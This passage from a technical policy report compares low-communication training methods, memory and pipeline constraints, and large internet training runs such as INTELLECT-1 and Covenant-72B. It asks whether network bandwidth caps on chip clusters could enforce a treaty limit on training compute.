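A central server could add up the messages and send back one result. But if 90 replicas each chose one entry in 32 at random, the sum would contain about 94% of all entries, so it would no longer be sparse. DeMo can reduce each entry of the sum to its sign before sending it back, which takes one bit and limits the download saving to a factor of 16. A server could also compress the sum again, using its own error buffer. *Sign compression for Muon* (Smirnova and Kravatskiy, 2026) proves that a method with one bit per parameter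 in each direction can converge if it applies error feedback to the gradient. If it applies error feedback to Muon's output, training can fail at any step size.

Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem by making all replicas send the same entries. Each replica chooses the entries for its own part of the model, and they all use the combined list one step later, so an ordinary all-reduce works again. On 32 chips, models with 345 million and 500 million parameters trained about as well as usual while sending 1% of the values. The replicas still exchanged values at every step, and the 100-fold reduction leaves out the data sent to share the list. Nobody seems to have combined this approach with long intervals between exchanges, where it would be most useful against a boundary cap.

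More replicas also make the model worse, as they do with plain DiLoCo. With 32 replicas and an interval of 50 steps, SparseLoCo's best loss was 2.88, compared with 2.93 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for ordinary training.

### Tests at 10 billion parameters or more

The controlled comparisons of these three methods all used small models, with up to about 1 billion parameters for DeMo, 2 billion for SparseLoCo and 720 million for LoRDO. SparseLoCo has also been tested at a much larger scale. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained with SparseLoCo over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could join, and an incentive scheme rewarded participants for their updates. The model's benchmark scores are broadly competitive with those of conventionally trained models of similar size. But a matching run without compression would have been too expensive, so nobody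 knows how much the compression reduced the model's quality.

Several startups, including Prime Intellect and Nous Research, have also trained models with around 10 billion parameters over the internet, as Kryś and colleagues report. Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, used DiLoCo with 8-bit exchanges, which only halves the data compared with 16 bits. With up to 14 participants, each exchange took 8.3 minutes on average, after 38 minutes of training. When Sarfi and colleagues used SparseLoCo to train an 8-billion-parameter model over the internet, an exchange took 12 seconds after 4.5 minutes of training, and the connection they monitored never carried more than 500 megabits per second. With a 70-billion-parameter model and 20 participants, an exchange took 70 seconds. Downloads peaked at just under 500 megabits per second and uploads at just under 110, because each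 participant received everyone else's updates but sent only its own.

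## What happens when the model is too large for one well-connected group of chips?

DiLoCo and the methods that followed it reduce the traffic between replicas but not the traffic inside them, so the chips that share a replica still need fast links. Under a boundary cap, each island must hold the whole model and everything needed to train it, and be fast enough to do its share of the run. If the model doesn't fit, the developer has to send part of a replica's internal traffic over the slow links between islands.

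### How much memory a replica takes

When a developer trains with AdamW in the usual way, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes of memory:

- 2 bytes for the weight that the chips use in their calculations
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, because many of the optimizer's changes are too small to register in a 16-bit number
- 8 bytes for AdamW's two running averages

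A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs 16 TB of memory. That would fill 200 H100s, which have 80 GB each, or 56 of the chips in NVIDIA's newest racks, which have 288 GB each.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bytes each | 80 GB chips | 288 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 6.5 TB | 81 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 10.7 TB | 135 | 38 |
| Trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 16 TB | 200 | 56 |
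| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 25.6 TB | 320 | 89 |

Activations need additional memory, and the amount depends on how much text the chips process at once and how many activations they recompute instead of storing.

By this count, DeepSeek-V3 would be slightly too large for the 10.2 TB of memory in the island of 128 H100s that Scher and Thiergart propose. A Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB, enough for V3 but not for V4-Pro.

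Lower precision changes both results. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes storing AdamW's two running averages in 2 bytes each, while keeping the gradients and the high-precision copy of the weights at 4 bytes each. If the working weights take 1 byte, the total is 13 bytes per parameter, and V3 fits in the 128-chip island with about 1.5 TB to spare. Muon keeps only one running average, which would reduce the total to 11 bytes. V4-Pro would then need about 18 TB and fit in one rack.

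Sharding, which divides the stored numbers among chips so that none keeps a full set, doesn't help much further. The 16-byte figure already assumes that an island stores each number only once. Islands could also divide the optimizer's records among themselves, as replicas in an ordinary cluster do, but they would then have to exchange gradients and new weights at every step, which takes about as much traffic as an all-reduce. Fully sharded training also divides the weights, so chips have to collect them again for each layer. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) calls this traffic the central reason that standard training of large models needs such fast links.

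A more promising option is to move the precise weights and the running averages to the servers' ordinary memory. The chips then hold only 4 bytes per parameter, so 50 H100s could hold a trillion-parameter model. A single server with eight H100s and 2 TB of ordinary memory could train a model of about 160 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. The extra traffic stays inside the server, so a boundary cap doesn't affect it.

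This solves the memory problem but not the speed problem. Finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days would need about 90 islands of 128 chips, or more than 1,400 islands of eight, if each chip ran at half the H100's peak 8-bit speed. At 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip, it would need about 230 of the larger islands or 3,600 of the smaller ones. Each island would train a separate replica, and the DiLoCo tests described earlier used no more than 64 replicas.

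### Sending a pipeline across slow links

A developer who has to split a replica between islands would probably choose pipeline parallelism, which sends the least data. If the replica's chips together perform C useful FLOP per second, each token uses A active parameters, and the model's width is h with b bytes per activation, then each boundary between stages needs

bandwidth in each direction = bhC/(6A)

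A replica of 128 chips, each performing 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, would process about 230,000 tokens per second when training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and a width of 7,168. At 2 bytes per activation, each token takes 14,336 bytes, so every boundary would carry about 3.3 GB/s forward and the same amount back. A replica that filled two islands of 128 chips would process twice as many tokens and need 6.6 GB/s in each direction.

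The interval H doesn't appear in the formula, because every token has to cross the boundary while the replica is training on it. For comparison, DiLoCo with H = 500 would need about 3.1 GB/s for the same replica if it handled 400,000 tokens per step. A developer can reduce DiLoCo's figure with a longer interval or sparser updates, but neither affects the pipeline's traffic.

A cap of 1 gigabit per second is 26 times too slow for this pipeline. At 1 megabit per second, fewer than nine tokens would cross the boundary each second, and training on 10 trillion tokens would take about 36,000 years.

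Larger models are easier to split in this way. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) calls this the square-cube law: multiplying two n×n matrices takes time proportional to n³, but sending the result takes time proportional to n². Llama 3.1 405B is 2.3 times as wide as DeepSeek-V3 but needs 11 times as much computation per token, so the same 128 chips would send only about 0.7 GB/s. Mixtures of experts lose much of this advantage because each token uses few of their parameters.

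### Bubbles and latency

Chips also sit idle while a pipeline fills and empties. A developer divides each batch into microbatches, which follow one another through the stages. With p stages and m microbatches, an ordinary schedule leaves each chip idle for a fraction (p−1)/(m+p−1) of the step, or 19% with 16 stages and 64 microbatches. DualPipe and similar schedules reduce this idle time.

Slow links make this worse in two ways. If a link takes longer to send a microbatch than a stage takes to process one, the link limits the speed of the whole pipeline. Latency, the delay before data arrives regardless of the link's bandwidth, also makes the pipeline take longer to fill. A developer can keep the chips busy during this delay by having more microbatches in progress, but the chips then have to store activations for each one until its backward pass.

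Ryabinin and colleagues measured both effects on V100s, an older NVIDIA chip, with one chip per stage and links of 500 megabits per second. The chips were busy 82% of the time with layers as wide as GPT-3's (12,288) and 32% of the time with layers a third as wide. Adding 100 milliseconds of round-trip latency, roughly the delay between continents, lowered these figures to 60% and 15%.

### SWARM

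Ryabinin and colleagues designed SWARM for cheap, unreliable machines that may drop out. Several machines hold a copy of each pipeline stage. A small program routes each microbatch, choosing a machine at every stage and favoring the faster ones. If a machine fails, another with the same stage takes over its work. Machines also move from stages with little work to stages with a backlog.

The team trained a language model on 400 T4s, a low-power NVIDIA chip, sending activations in 8 bits over links with a reported speed of less than 200 megabits per second. The model learned about as well as one trained conventionally on 128 A100s.

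But the model was unusual in that each group of 16 layers shared one set of weights, so it had only 1 billion parameters while needing as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model. With shared weights, the T4s reached 92% of the speed they would have had with perfect links. With ordinary layers, they reached 46%, and the faster A100s reached only 32%.

Faster chips finish sooner and then wait longer for data. The problem is especially severe for an island, because all 128 chips in the example would depend on one outside link, and together they do almost 800 times as much work as a T4 at its peak.

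### Compressing activations

Activations are harder to compress than updates. Error feedback can correct a bad update later, but an error in activations enters the next layer's calculations, and each further boundary between parts of the model adds more error. Bian, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does compressing activations help model parallel training?*, tried three families of compression in more than 160 settings and concluded that splitting a model poses fundamentally different problems from data parallelism. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, prove that the errors can grow exponentially with the number of layers. When they tried to compress activations about 100-fold by sending only the largest entries or a low-rank approximation, training failed. Quantization also failed, even though it can compress activations at most 16-fold.

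The team, from Pluralis Research, changed the model instead so that its activations compress without error:

1. Before training, every machine receives the same list of 40 directions, out of the 4,096 that make up the model's width.
2. In each layer, the matrices that produce the final results may write only along those 40 directions. A layer adds its results to the activations it received, so after any number of layers the activations are still the token's starting values plus some mixture of the 40 directions.
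3. The sender subtracts the fixed part of the starting values, which the receiver can look up for itself, and sends 40 numbers per token instead of 4,096.
4. The receiver rebuilds the activations exactly. The gradients return in the same compressed form.

Researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight chips joined by links of 80 megabits per second. With compression, it processed 592 tokens per second, compared with 36 without compression and 603 over links of 100 gigabits per second. After 12 hours, its perplexity was about the same as with the fast links. They also spread an 8-billion-parameter model over four regions in North America, Europe and Asia, with links of 60 to 350 megabits per second. Training with compression ran as fast as in a single region, and 13 times as fast as without compression.

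No information is lost in transmission, but the layers' outputs can now vary along only about 1% of the usual directions, which could make the model worse. Ramasinghe and colleagues found no such harm, but two later studies did.

*Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined the method with SparseLoCo so that groups of poorly connected machines could together form one replica. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky, 2026) tested the method against a new one, in which each boundary learns its own set of directions during training.

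| Test | Parameters | Compression | Loss without compression | Loss with compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeidi and colleagues, fixed directions | 512 million | 8 times | 2.73 | 2.84 |
| Obeidi and colleagues, fixed directions | 512 million | 96 times | 2.73 | 2.96 |
| Obeidi and colleagues, fixed directions | 1 billion | 8 times | 2.75 | 2.91 |
| Janson and colleagues, Subspace Networks | 1 billion | 8 times | 2.68 | 3.05 to 3.08 |
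| Janson and colleagues, learned directions | 1 billion | 8 times | 2.68 | 2.72 to 2.73 |

Making up for the loss at 96-fold compression would take roughly five times as much computation, according to the scaling relation that Charles and colleagues found. It may take less in practice, since Obeidi and colleagues recovered about half the difference at 8-fold compression by training on 20% more text. Some of the disagreement may come from the studies' different data and settings, and from Janson and colleagues comparing everything with a model trained using Muon.

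Learned directions look much better, but nobody seems to have tested them above 1 billion parameters. Janson and colleagues also doubled the compression to 16-fold by quantizing the numbers, with a loss of only 2.74 to 2.76. But that model scored about as well as random guessing on benchmark questions, which is hard to reconcile with such a low loss, so I wouldn't rely on the 16-fold figure.

Pluralis has since used fixed directions in a much longer run. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model split into seven stages, most of them on consumer chips with ordinary internet connections. Without compression, each microbatch of 4,096 tokens would have required sending 671 megabits across every boundary between stages, which would take more than three seconds on the slowest connections allowed. Compression reduced the data about 100-fold. In the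 stages open to volunteers, a typical machine spent 139 milliseconds waiting for each microbatch and 276 milliseconds computing.

The chips in those stages were busy less than half the time, compared with more than 80% for the well-connected machines that Pluralis ran at each end of the pipeline. Some of this idle time was deliberate, because Pluralis kept spare machines in the middle stages in case volunteers left. The model's loss stayed close to that of a conventional reference run, but the reference model used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't show how much the compression raised the loss.

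*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) calls pipeline training over slow networks "well established." That seems fair for models with up to about 9 billion parameters on consumer hardware, but it is less well supported for a model too large for an island of 128 H100s. The whole Agora pipeline did about as much useful work as two dozen of the chips in the example, and it used dozens of separate internet connections.

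Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models will need less bandwidth for the same amount of computation, by the same reasoning as the square-cube law. This holds at a fixed chip speed, but an island of fast chips processes far more tokens per second and so needs more bandwidth. Even with 100-fold compression, the 128-chip example would need about 265 megabits per second in each direction, which fits under a cap of 1 gigabit per second but is about 265 times a cap of 1 megabit per second.

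### Why other ways of splitting a model are harder

In mid-2025, Kryś and colleagues considered it an open question whether pipeline or tensor parallelism could achieve savings like DiLoCo's. The results since then concern pipelines. Tensor parallelism requires much more communication because chips have to add up partial results four times per layer. If two islands split every layer of a model with DeepSeek-V3's width and 61 layers, each would send about 244 times as much data as across a pipeline boundary, or roughly 800 GB/s in the example. Every microbatch would also have to wait for 244 exchanges in turn, which adds 2.4 seconds if each takes 10 milliseconds. Ryabinin and colleagues estimate that splitting layers over links of 500 megabits per second becomes practical only when layers are more than 65,536 units wide, four times Llama's width.

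Expert parallelism is nearly as demanding. If two islands each held half of DeepSeek-V3's experts, almost every token would need experts on both islands at each of the 58 mixture-of-experts layers. At DeepSeek's 3 bytes per activation for each round trip, the forward and backward passes would together send about 2.5 MB per token between the islands, compared with 29 KB across a pipeline boundary.

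### Can islands train different experts?

One way to avoid this traffic is to let each island train only some of the experts. In *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026), each machine trains its own subset on local text for a number of steps, and the machines then combine their results. Each machine needs gradients and optimizer records only for the experts it trains. Suppose almost all of a trillion-parameter model consists of experts and ten islands each train a tenth of them. If an island also keeps the other experts' weights so that it can run the whole model, it needs about 3.4 TB of memory, instead of the 16 TB it would need to train every expert.

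This avoids the need for a full set of training records in every island, but each expert then learns only from the text on its own island, about a tenth of the total in the example. In ordinary training, it would learn from every suitable token in the whole batch. An expert in a rare subject might get very little text on it. The islands could take turns training each expert, but they would then have to send the optimizer's records along with it or reset them. *FoMoE* (2026) also uses mixtures of experts to try to avoid full replicas, so better versions may follow.

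### Memory as a limit alongside bandwidth

Under a cap of 1 megabit per second, splitting a large replica between islands is impractical even with 100-fold compression, so the memory inside one island largely determines how big a model the developer can train. Under a cap of 1 gigabit per second, the developer can get around the memory limit by accepting a worse model or spending more on computation. A limit on island size therefore needs a tight boundary cap to work, and it would have to count memory, including the servers' ordinary memory, as well as chips.

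A chip-level cap slows the links inside every island, so it can slow training even when a replica fits in one island. Kryś and colleagues therefore suggest that export controls could focus more on the networking inside servers. But developers can get around such a cap with chips that have more memory. One layer of DeepSeek-V3 has about 11 billion parameters and needs about 180 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, so it fits on a single 288 GB chip. A developer could put each of the 61 layers on its own chip and use only pipeline parallelism, with no tensor or expert traffic.

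At the speed NVIDIA reported for its GB300 chips, each boundary in that pipeline would carry about 6.5 GB/s in each direction. The H800's NVLink, which delivered about 160 GB/s in practice, would be nearly 25 times faster than necessary. However, with 400,000 tokens per step in microbatches of 4,096, an ordinary schedule would leave the chips idle about 38% of the time, and each expert would process only about 128 tokens at once, which would probably make poor use of the chip. Even so, a chip-level cap would have to be far stricter than the H800's to make this arrangement impractical.

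## How large are the models trained this way so far?

Covenant-72B was the largest model anyone had trained over the internet when Covenant AI described it in March 2026. Training it took about 4.8×10^23 FLOP, roughly a seventh of what DeepSeek-V3 took and half the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

The table covers three of the largest pre-training runs conducted over the internet. Pre-training is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Compute is estimated at 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

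| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Sites and links | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | October to November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | Up to 14 servers, 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second | Close to LLaMA-7B |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | Servers on the internet | Worse than Llama 2 7B |
| Covenant-72B | Reported March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | Up to 20 peers at a time, 0.5 gigabits per second down and 0.11 up | Close to Llama 2 70B |

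### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in six weeks. Thirty contributors on three continents lent servers with eight H100s each, and each server trained on its own for 100 steps before syncing with the others.

Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, measured how distance affected the exchanges. Among servers in the United States, the median exchange took 103 seconds and the chips spent 96% of their time computing. With European servers added, the exchange took 382 seconds and computing time fell to 86%. With Asian servers as well, the figures were 469 seconds and 83%.

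The connections were probably slower in practice than the range in the table. In an all-reduce among 14 servers, each server sends almost 19 GB, and sending that much in 469 seconds requires only about 0.3 gigabits per second. A cap of 1 gigabit per second would therefore have barely slowed the global version of this run.

The model did about as well as LLaMA-7B, which Meta trained in 2023 on the same number of tokens. It scored higher on MMLU, a large set of exam questions (37.5 against 35.1), and lower on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a passage (72.3 against 78.2). LLaMA-7B used about 30% less compute to train, but the two models were trained on different text, so the scores don't isolate the effect of DiLoCo.

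### Consilience

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* announced a plan to train Consilience on 20 trillion tokens. The method, DisTrO, builds on DeMo. Servers exchange compressed updates after every step but apply each one a step late, so they can keep training while the data is in transit.

The checkpoint that Covenant AI later tested had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, 6% of the planned total. By then Nous had moved on from the run. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents the run as proof that training over the internet works at this size, and says the company is now moving "from provability to performance."

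Consilience scored below Llama 2 7B on all seven of Covenant AI's tests, although its training used more than three times as much compute. On MMLU it got 24.2%, about the same as random guessing. The compression may not be the cause, because a model stopped so early in its schedule usually still has a high learning rate, which lowers its scores. Nous had also planned to release a version without the final phase of training on selected text that usually raises benchmark scores. Nobody seems to have trained the same model conventionally for comparison.

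### How Covenant-72B's participants trained it

A cryptocurrency network called Bittensor handled the rewards for Covenant-72B's participants, or peers. Each peer needed at least eight B200s, a newer NVIDIA chip than the H100. As *Covenant-72B* describes it, a round of training went as follows:

1. Each peer trained alone for 30 steps on text assigned to it, then uploaded a compressed update to cloud storage.
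2. A validator applied a sample of the updates to the model and measured whether each one lowered the loss. If an update helped more on random text than on the peer's assigned text, the peer got a negative score, since it might have copied someone else's work.
3. The validator combined these results with each peer's past record and selected up to 20 updates.
4. Every peer downloaded the selected updates, averaged them and began the next round from the same weights. The software rescaled the updates first, so that a single unusually large one couldn't dominate the average.

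On average, about 24 peers submitted updates in each round and the validator used 17. At least 70 different peers contributed over the run. Fewer took part than planned, so the team held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to reach the intended number of tokens. Late in training the loss stopped improving, and lowering the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 helped.

### How much data the peers exchanged

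Each round had 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. The developers report that SparseLoCo compressed the updates more than 146-fold. Each peer sent one entry in 64, using 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, which is a 146-fold reduction from 32-bit numbers or a 73-fold reduction from 16-bit numbers. With this compression and 30 steps between exchanges, a peer uploaded about 2,200 times less data than if it had sent 16-bit gradients at every step.

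The reported link speeds are hard to reconcile with these settings. One compressed update is about 2 GB, so each of the 20 peers had to download about 37 GB per round. Doing this in 70 seconds takes more than 4 gigabits per second, but the developers give a limit of 500 megabits per second per node. The numbers would roughly agree if that limit applied to each of a server's eight chips. If it applied to the whole server, an exchange would have taken about 12 minutes, and the chips would have been computing only about 62% of the time.

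On either reading, the run is evidence about caps of 0.5 to 5 gigabits per second. Under Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 megabit per second, downloading the updates for one round would take about three days. The run had roughly 5,500 rounds, so it would have taken more than 40 years.

### Is the comparison with Llama 2 70B informative?

Covenant AI compared the model with two conventionally trained models of similar size, Llama 2 70B and K2, and with several smaller ones. The table shows four of the seven tests.

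| Model | Training FLOP | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8×10^23 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| K2 (65 billion parameters) | 5.5×10^23 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4×10^23 | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4×10^22 | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 | 69.4 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6×10^22 | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Consilience | 2.9×10^23 | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 57.0 |

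(INTELLECT-1's scores are lower than those its own developers reported because Covenant AI gave the models no worked examples.)

The comparison shows that training with rare, heavily compressed exchanges didn't ruin a model of this size. Covenant-72B used nearly six times as much compute as Llama 2 7B and beat it on six of the seven tests, most of them by a wide margin, so the extra compute clearly improved the results.

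Comparing Covenant-72B with Llama 2 is a poor way to measure how much compute the method wasted. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and developers have since become much better at choosing training text. Covenant-72B learned mostly from a newer collection of filtered web pages. Its final training phase used about 14 billion tokens, more than a quarter of them from examples of following instructions, which could raise scores on exam-style tests like MMLU. Its developers attribute the differences between the two models mainly to data and training recipes.

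Better data could easily hide a moderate penalty. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to DiLoCo implies that 20 replicas need about twice as much computation as one to reach the same loss. SparseLoCo may do better or worse than that, but a comparison between models with different data and designs couldn't detect a factor of two. K2 is a closer match to Covenant-72B in compute. Covenant-72B beat it on three tests and lost on four, but K2's training data was different too.

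### Newer runs

In November 2026, Core Automation reported training a 32-billion-parameter mixture of experts across two sites. Matching Covenant-72B's compute would have taken about 2.5 trillion tokens if each token used all 32 billion parameters, and more in practice because a mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each token. Training across two sites is also the easiest case for methods like DiLoCo.

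Nous has made a more direct comparison, though not in pre-training. According to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, the company gave two copies of an existing 36-billion-parameter model the same further training, one conventionally and the other on 24 internet-connected nodes. The internet version trained about as fast and scored better on a set of tests. This is encouraging, but further training changes a model much less than pre-training does. Nous also used a different optimizer for each version, so the better scores may not have come from how the nodes communicated.

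### The gap to the frontier

Even a university project with donated chips now trains at a larger scale than these low-communication runs. In August 2026, the Marin project, which began at Stanford, started a conventional run of a 535-billion-parameter mixture of experts. A foundation set up by NVIDIA's chief executive and his wife donated the compute, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The project planned to perform about 2.7×10^24 FLOP in three months on 11 of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026).

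The research group Epoch AI estimated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the largest internet training runs were about 1,000 times smaller than the run for Grok 4, a frontier model that xAI released in 2025. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

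| Model or limit | Training FLOP | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 | 2 |
| Marin's 535-billion-parameter model (planned) | 2.7×10^24 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3×10^24 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 80 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | less than 10^26 | less than 210 |
| Grok 4 | several times 10^26 | about 1,000 |

The gap to some of the best models of 2026 is therefore a factor of 200 or less, rather than 1,000. That is still large, but a treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP is far below the frontier, and internet training is already within a factor of about two of that limit.

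### Has Epoch AI's forecast held up?

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralized training runs over the internet had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year. Frontier training compute was growing about 5-fold a year, so these runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch doubted that the trends would continue, and concluded that these runs were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

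Growth since then seems to have been much slower than the trend. The largest run that Epoch listed in December 2025 was Consilience, at 2.9×10^23 FLOP by the count used here. (Epoch's figure of up to 6×10^23 is higher than training on 1.2 trillion tokens would imply.) Another 20-fold increase would have produced a run of about 6×10^24 FLOP by December 2026. Covenant-72B used only 1.7 times as much compute as Consilience, and no run near 6×10^24 FLOP seems to have appeared. Core Automation's model would have needed at least 30 trillion tokens to reach that size. One year is a short test, since a single large run could restore the trend, but the record so far supports Epoch's doubts about catching up.

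Epoch based those doubts on how many chips a decentralized project could gather. It considered two precedents:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4×10^18 FLOP per second. At that speed, a hundred-day run would reach about 2×10^25 FLOP.
- Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data center of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3×10^27 FLOP.

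By the batch size and timing in *Covenant-72B*, 20 peers together performed about 8×10^16 useful FLOP per second, so matching Folding@home would take a 30-fold expansion. (Epoch prints 9×10^17 for the same network, but its own forecast that networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold fits the lower figure much better.)

### Do chips or links limit these runs?

So far, the main limit seems to be the number of chips. Covenant-72B's 20 peers had about 160 chips in total, if each contributed the minimum of eight, while Marin has 792. Covenant-72B averaged about 500 trillion useful FLOP per second per chip, including time spent waiting for data. Marin's plan works out to about 440 trillion per chip on hardware of the same generation. Marin's model is sparse, which makes it harder to run efficiently, but Covenant clearly didn't lose most of its computing power because of its internet links.

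The shortage of chips has more to do with money than with technology. Companies that can afford frontier runs can also afford data centers, where training is easier, so Epoch AI expects them to leave internet training to smaller firms. Even Prime Intellect went back to a centralized cluster for INTELLECT-3, a later model it made by further training an existing one. But a government evading a treaty might already own tens of thousands of chips and lack only the links between them.

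Such a government would run into limits that Covenant AI hasn't had to face. At the speed of Covenant's peers, DeepSeek-V3's compute would take about 95 peers for a hundred days, and 10^26 FLOP would take about 2,900. Two things break down on the way:

- **Downloads.** For a model of the same size, each peer would have to download about 185 GB per round with 95 peers and 5.7 TB with 2,900. An ordinary all-reduce of uncompressed 16-bit gradients would take only about 290 GB, so compression would have become worse than useless.
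- **Batch size.** Each peer processed about 390,000 tokens per step. With 95 peers, the total would be 37 million, near the estimates of the critical batch size given earlier. With 2,900 it would be over a billion, and most of the computation would be wasted.

Larger islands would help with both, because fewer replicas would have to exchange updates. But a run with a hundred large islands would still have about five times as many replicas as Covenant-72B.

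Epoch is more optimistic about bandwidth. It calculates that INTELLECT-1's links could have supported a model eight times as large if the servers had sent a quarter of the entries at 4 bits each instead of all of them at 8 bits. Developers would normally train a model that size with 64 times as much compute. However, Epoch doesn't count the bits needed to show which entries the servers sent. Including them lowers the reduction in data sent from 8-fold to about 4.4-fold, and the increase in compute from 64-fold to about 20-fold. Epoch also acknowledges that developers haven't tested many of these techniques together or at scale.

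### Which runs had fast links inside each site?

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B used servers with eight data-center chips joined by NVLink, and Nous designed Consilience to fit on one such server. In all three runs, a server held a complete replica of the model and only the updates between replicas crossed the internet, so the runs are evidence about boundary caps.

In Covenant-72B, this design depended heavily on the links between chips within each server. Each peer sharded the weights across its eight chips, which by a rough calculation requires at least 9 GB/s per chip, about 150 times the stated download limit for the whole server. The H800's NVLink could carry well over ten times the required 9 GB/s, so a chip-level cap as mild as the H800's would probably not have slowed this run much either.

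Pluralis's Agora run is the main exception, because it split a single replica across the internet. Its model was only about an eighth the size of Covenant-72B.

### Multi-site training at large companies

Large AI companies already train across several buildings or cities, at a much larger scale than any of these projects. Kryś and colleagues treat this as separate from community training over the internet. The companies' training provides little evidence about boundary caps because their sites have extremely fast connections.

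Companies train models across several data centers mainly to get enough electricity. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*, reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centers because of limits on power and cooling. Google trained its first Gemini models across several sites, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio connects hundreds of thousands of chips in many buildings. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Prometheus*, write that the chips function as one machine, and that Meta gave each chip in the first generation of racks 800 gigabits per second of network bandwidth. That is 1,600 times the bandwidth of a home connection of 500 megabits per second.

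Links between distant sites are also fast:

- Internet2's *Building hyperscale infrastructure for AI research* describes a connection of 57.6 terabits per second between two data centers 300 km apart.
- StorageReview's *WhiteFiber's Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster* covers a commercial link of 111.2 terabits per second between sites 52 miles apart.
- Microsoft says that the network joining its AI data centers supports up to 400 terabits per second.

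Two sites linked at 57.6 terabits per second could exchange a full set of Llama 3.1 405B's gradients in about 0.11 seconds. A training step for that model took 6.2 seconds, so the sites could synchronize at every step, as in ordinary training, without DiLoCo or compression. Over a 1-megabit-per-second link, the same exchange would take 75 days.

Delay is often the harder problem over long distances, but engineers can partly hide it. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-4, first on 3,072 chips in one data center and then across two data centers about 1,000 km apart. Its engineers split the traffic between the sites into chunks and sent them while the chips kept calculating. This method can't compensate for a link with thousands of times too little bandwidth.

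In the most relevant test by a large company, Google used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Companies may have little reason to repeat this with a frontier model. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI outlines a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they try anything similar.

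## Can a cap be tight enough to stop training and still leave the chips useful?

Developers have trained models with low-communication methods over links of tens of megabits to several gigabits per second, so a boundary cap that stops such training has to be tighter than that. It also has to leave an island enough bandwidth to take in prompts and send out answers. For text, a cap can still fit between what serving needs and what training needs, but the gap is smaller than the raw difference in traffic suggests.

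### From 1 gigabyte to 1 megabit per second

One early proposal would have held chips to less than 1 GB/s with anything outside an approved group. According to Ansari, it came from a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, proposed the Fixed Set, which would build such a group into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which Kulp co-wrote, describes how it would work:

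1. The manufacturer assembles chips into a pod and authorizes each one to exchange data at high speed only with the others in it.
2. Security hardware in the pod confirms that every connection is an approved one.
3. The chips test themselves for unauthorized changes, such as altered firmware or extra chips, and shut down if they find any.
4. Data can still leave the pod, but only over a very slow link.

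Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and failed chips are hard to replace in a fixed group. The same paper therefore describes an adjustable cap as an alternative. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and exchanges data only with chips whose identities it has checked, up to a maximum number that a regulator can raise or lower.

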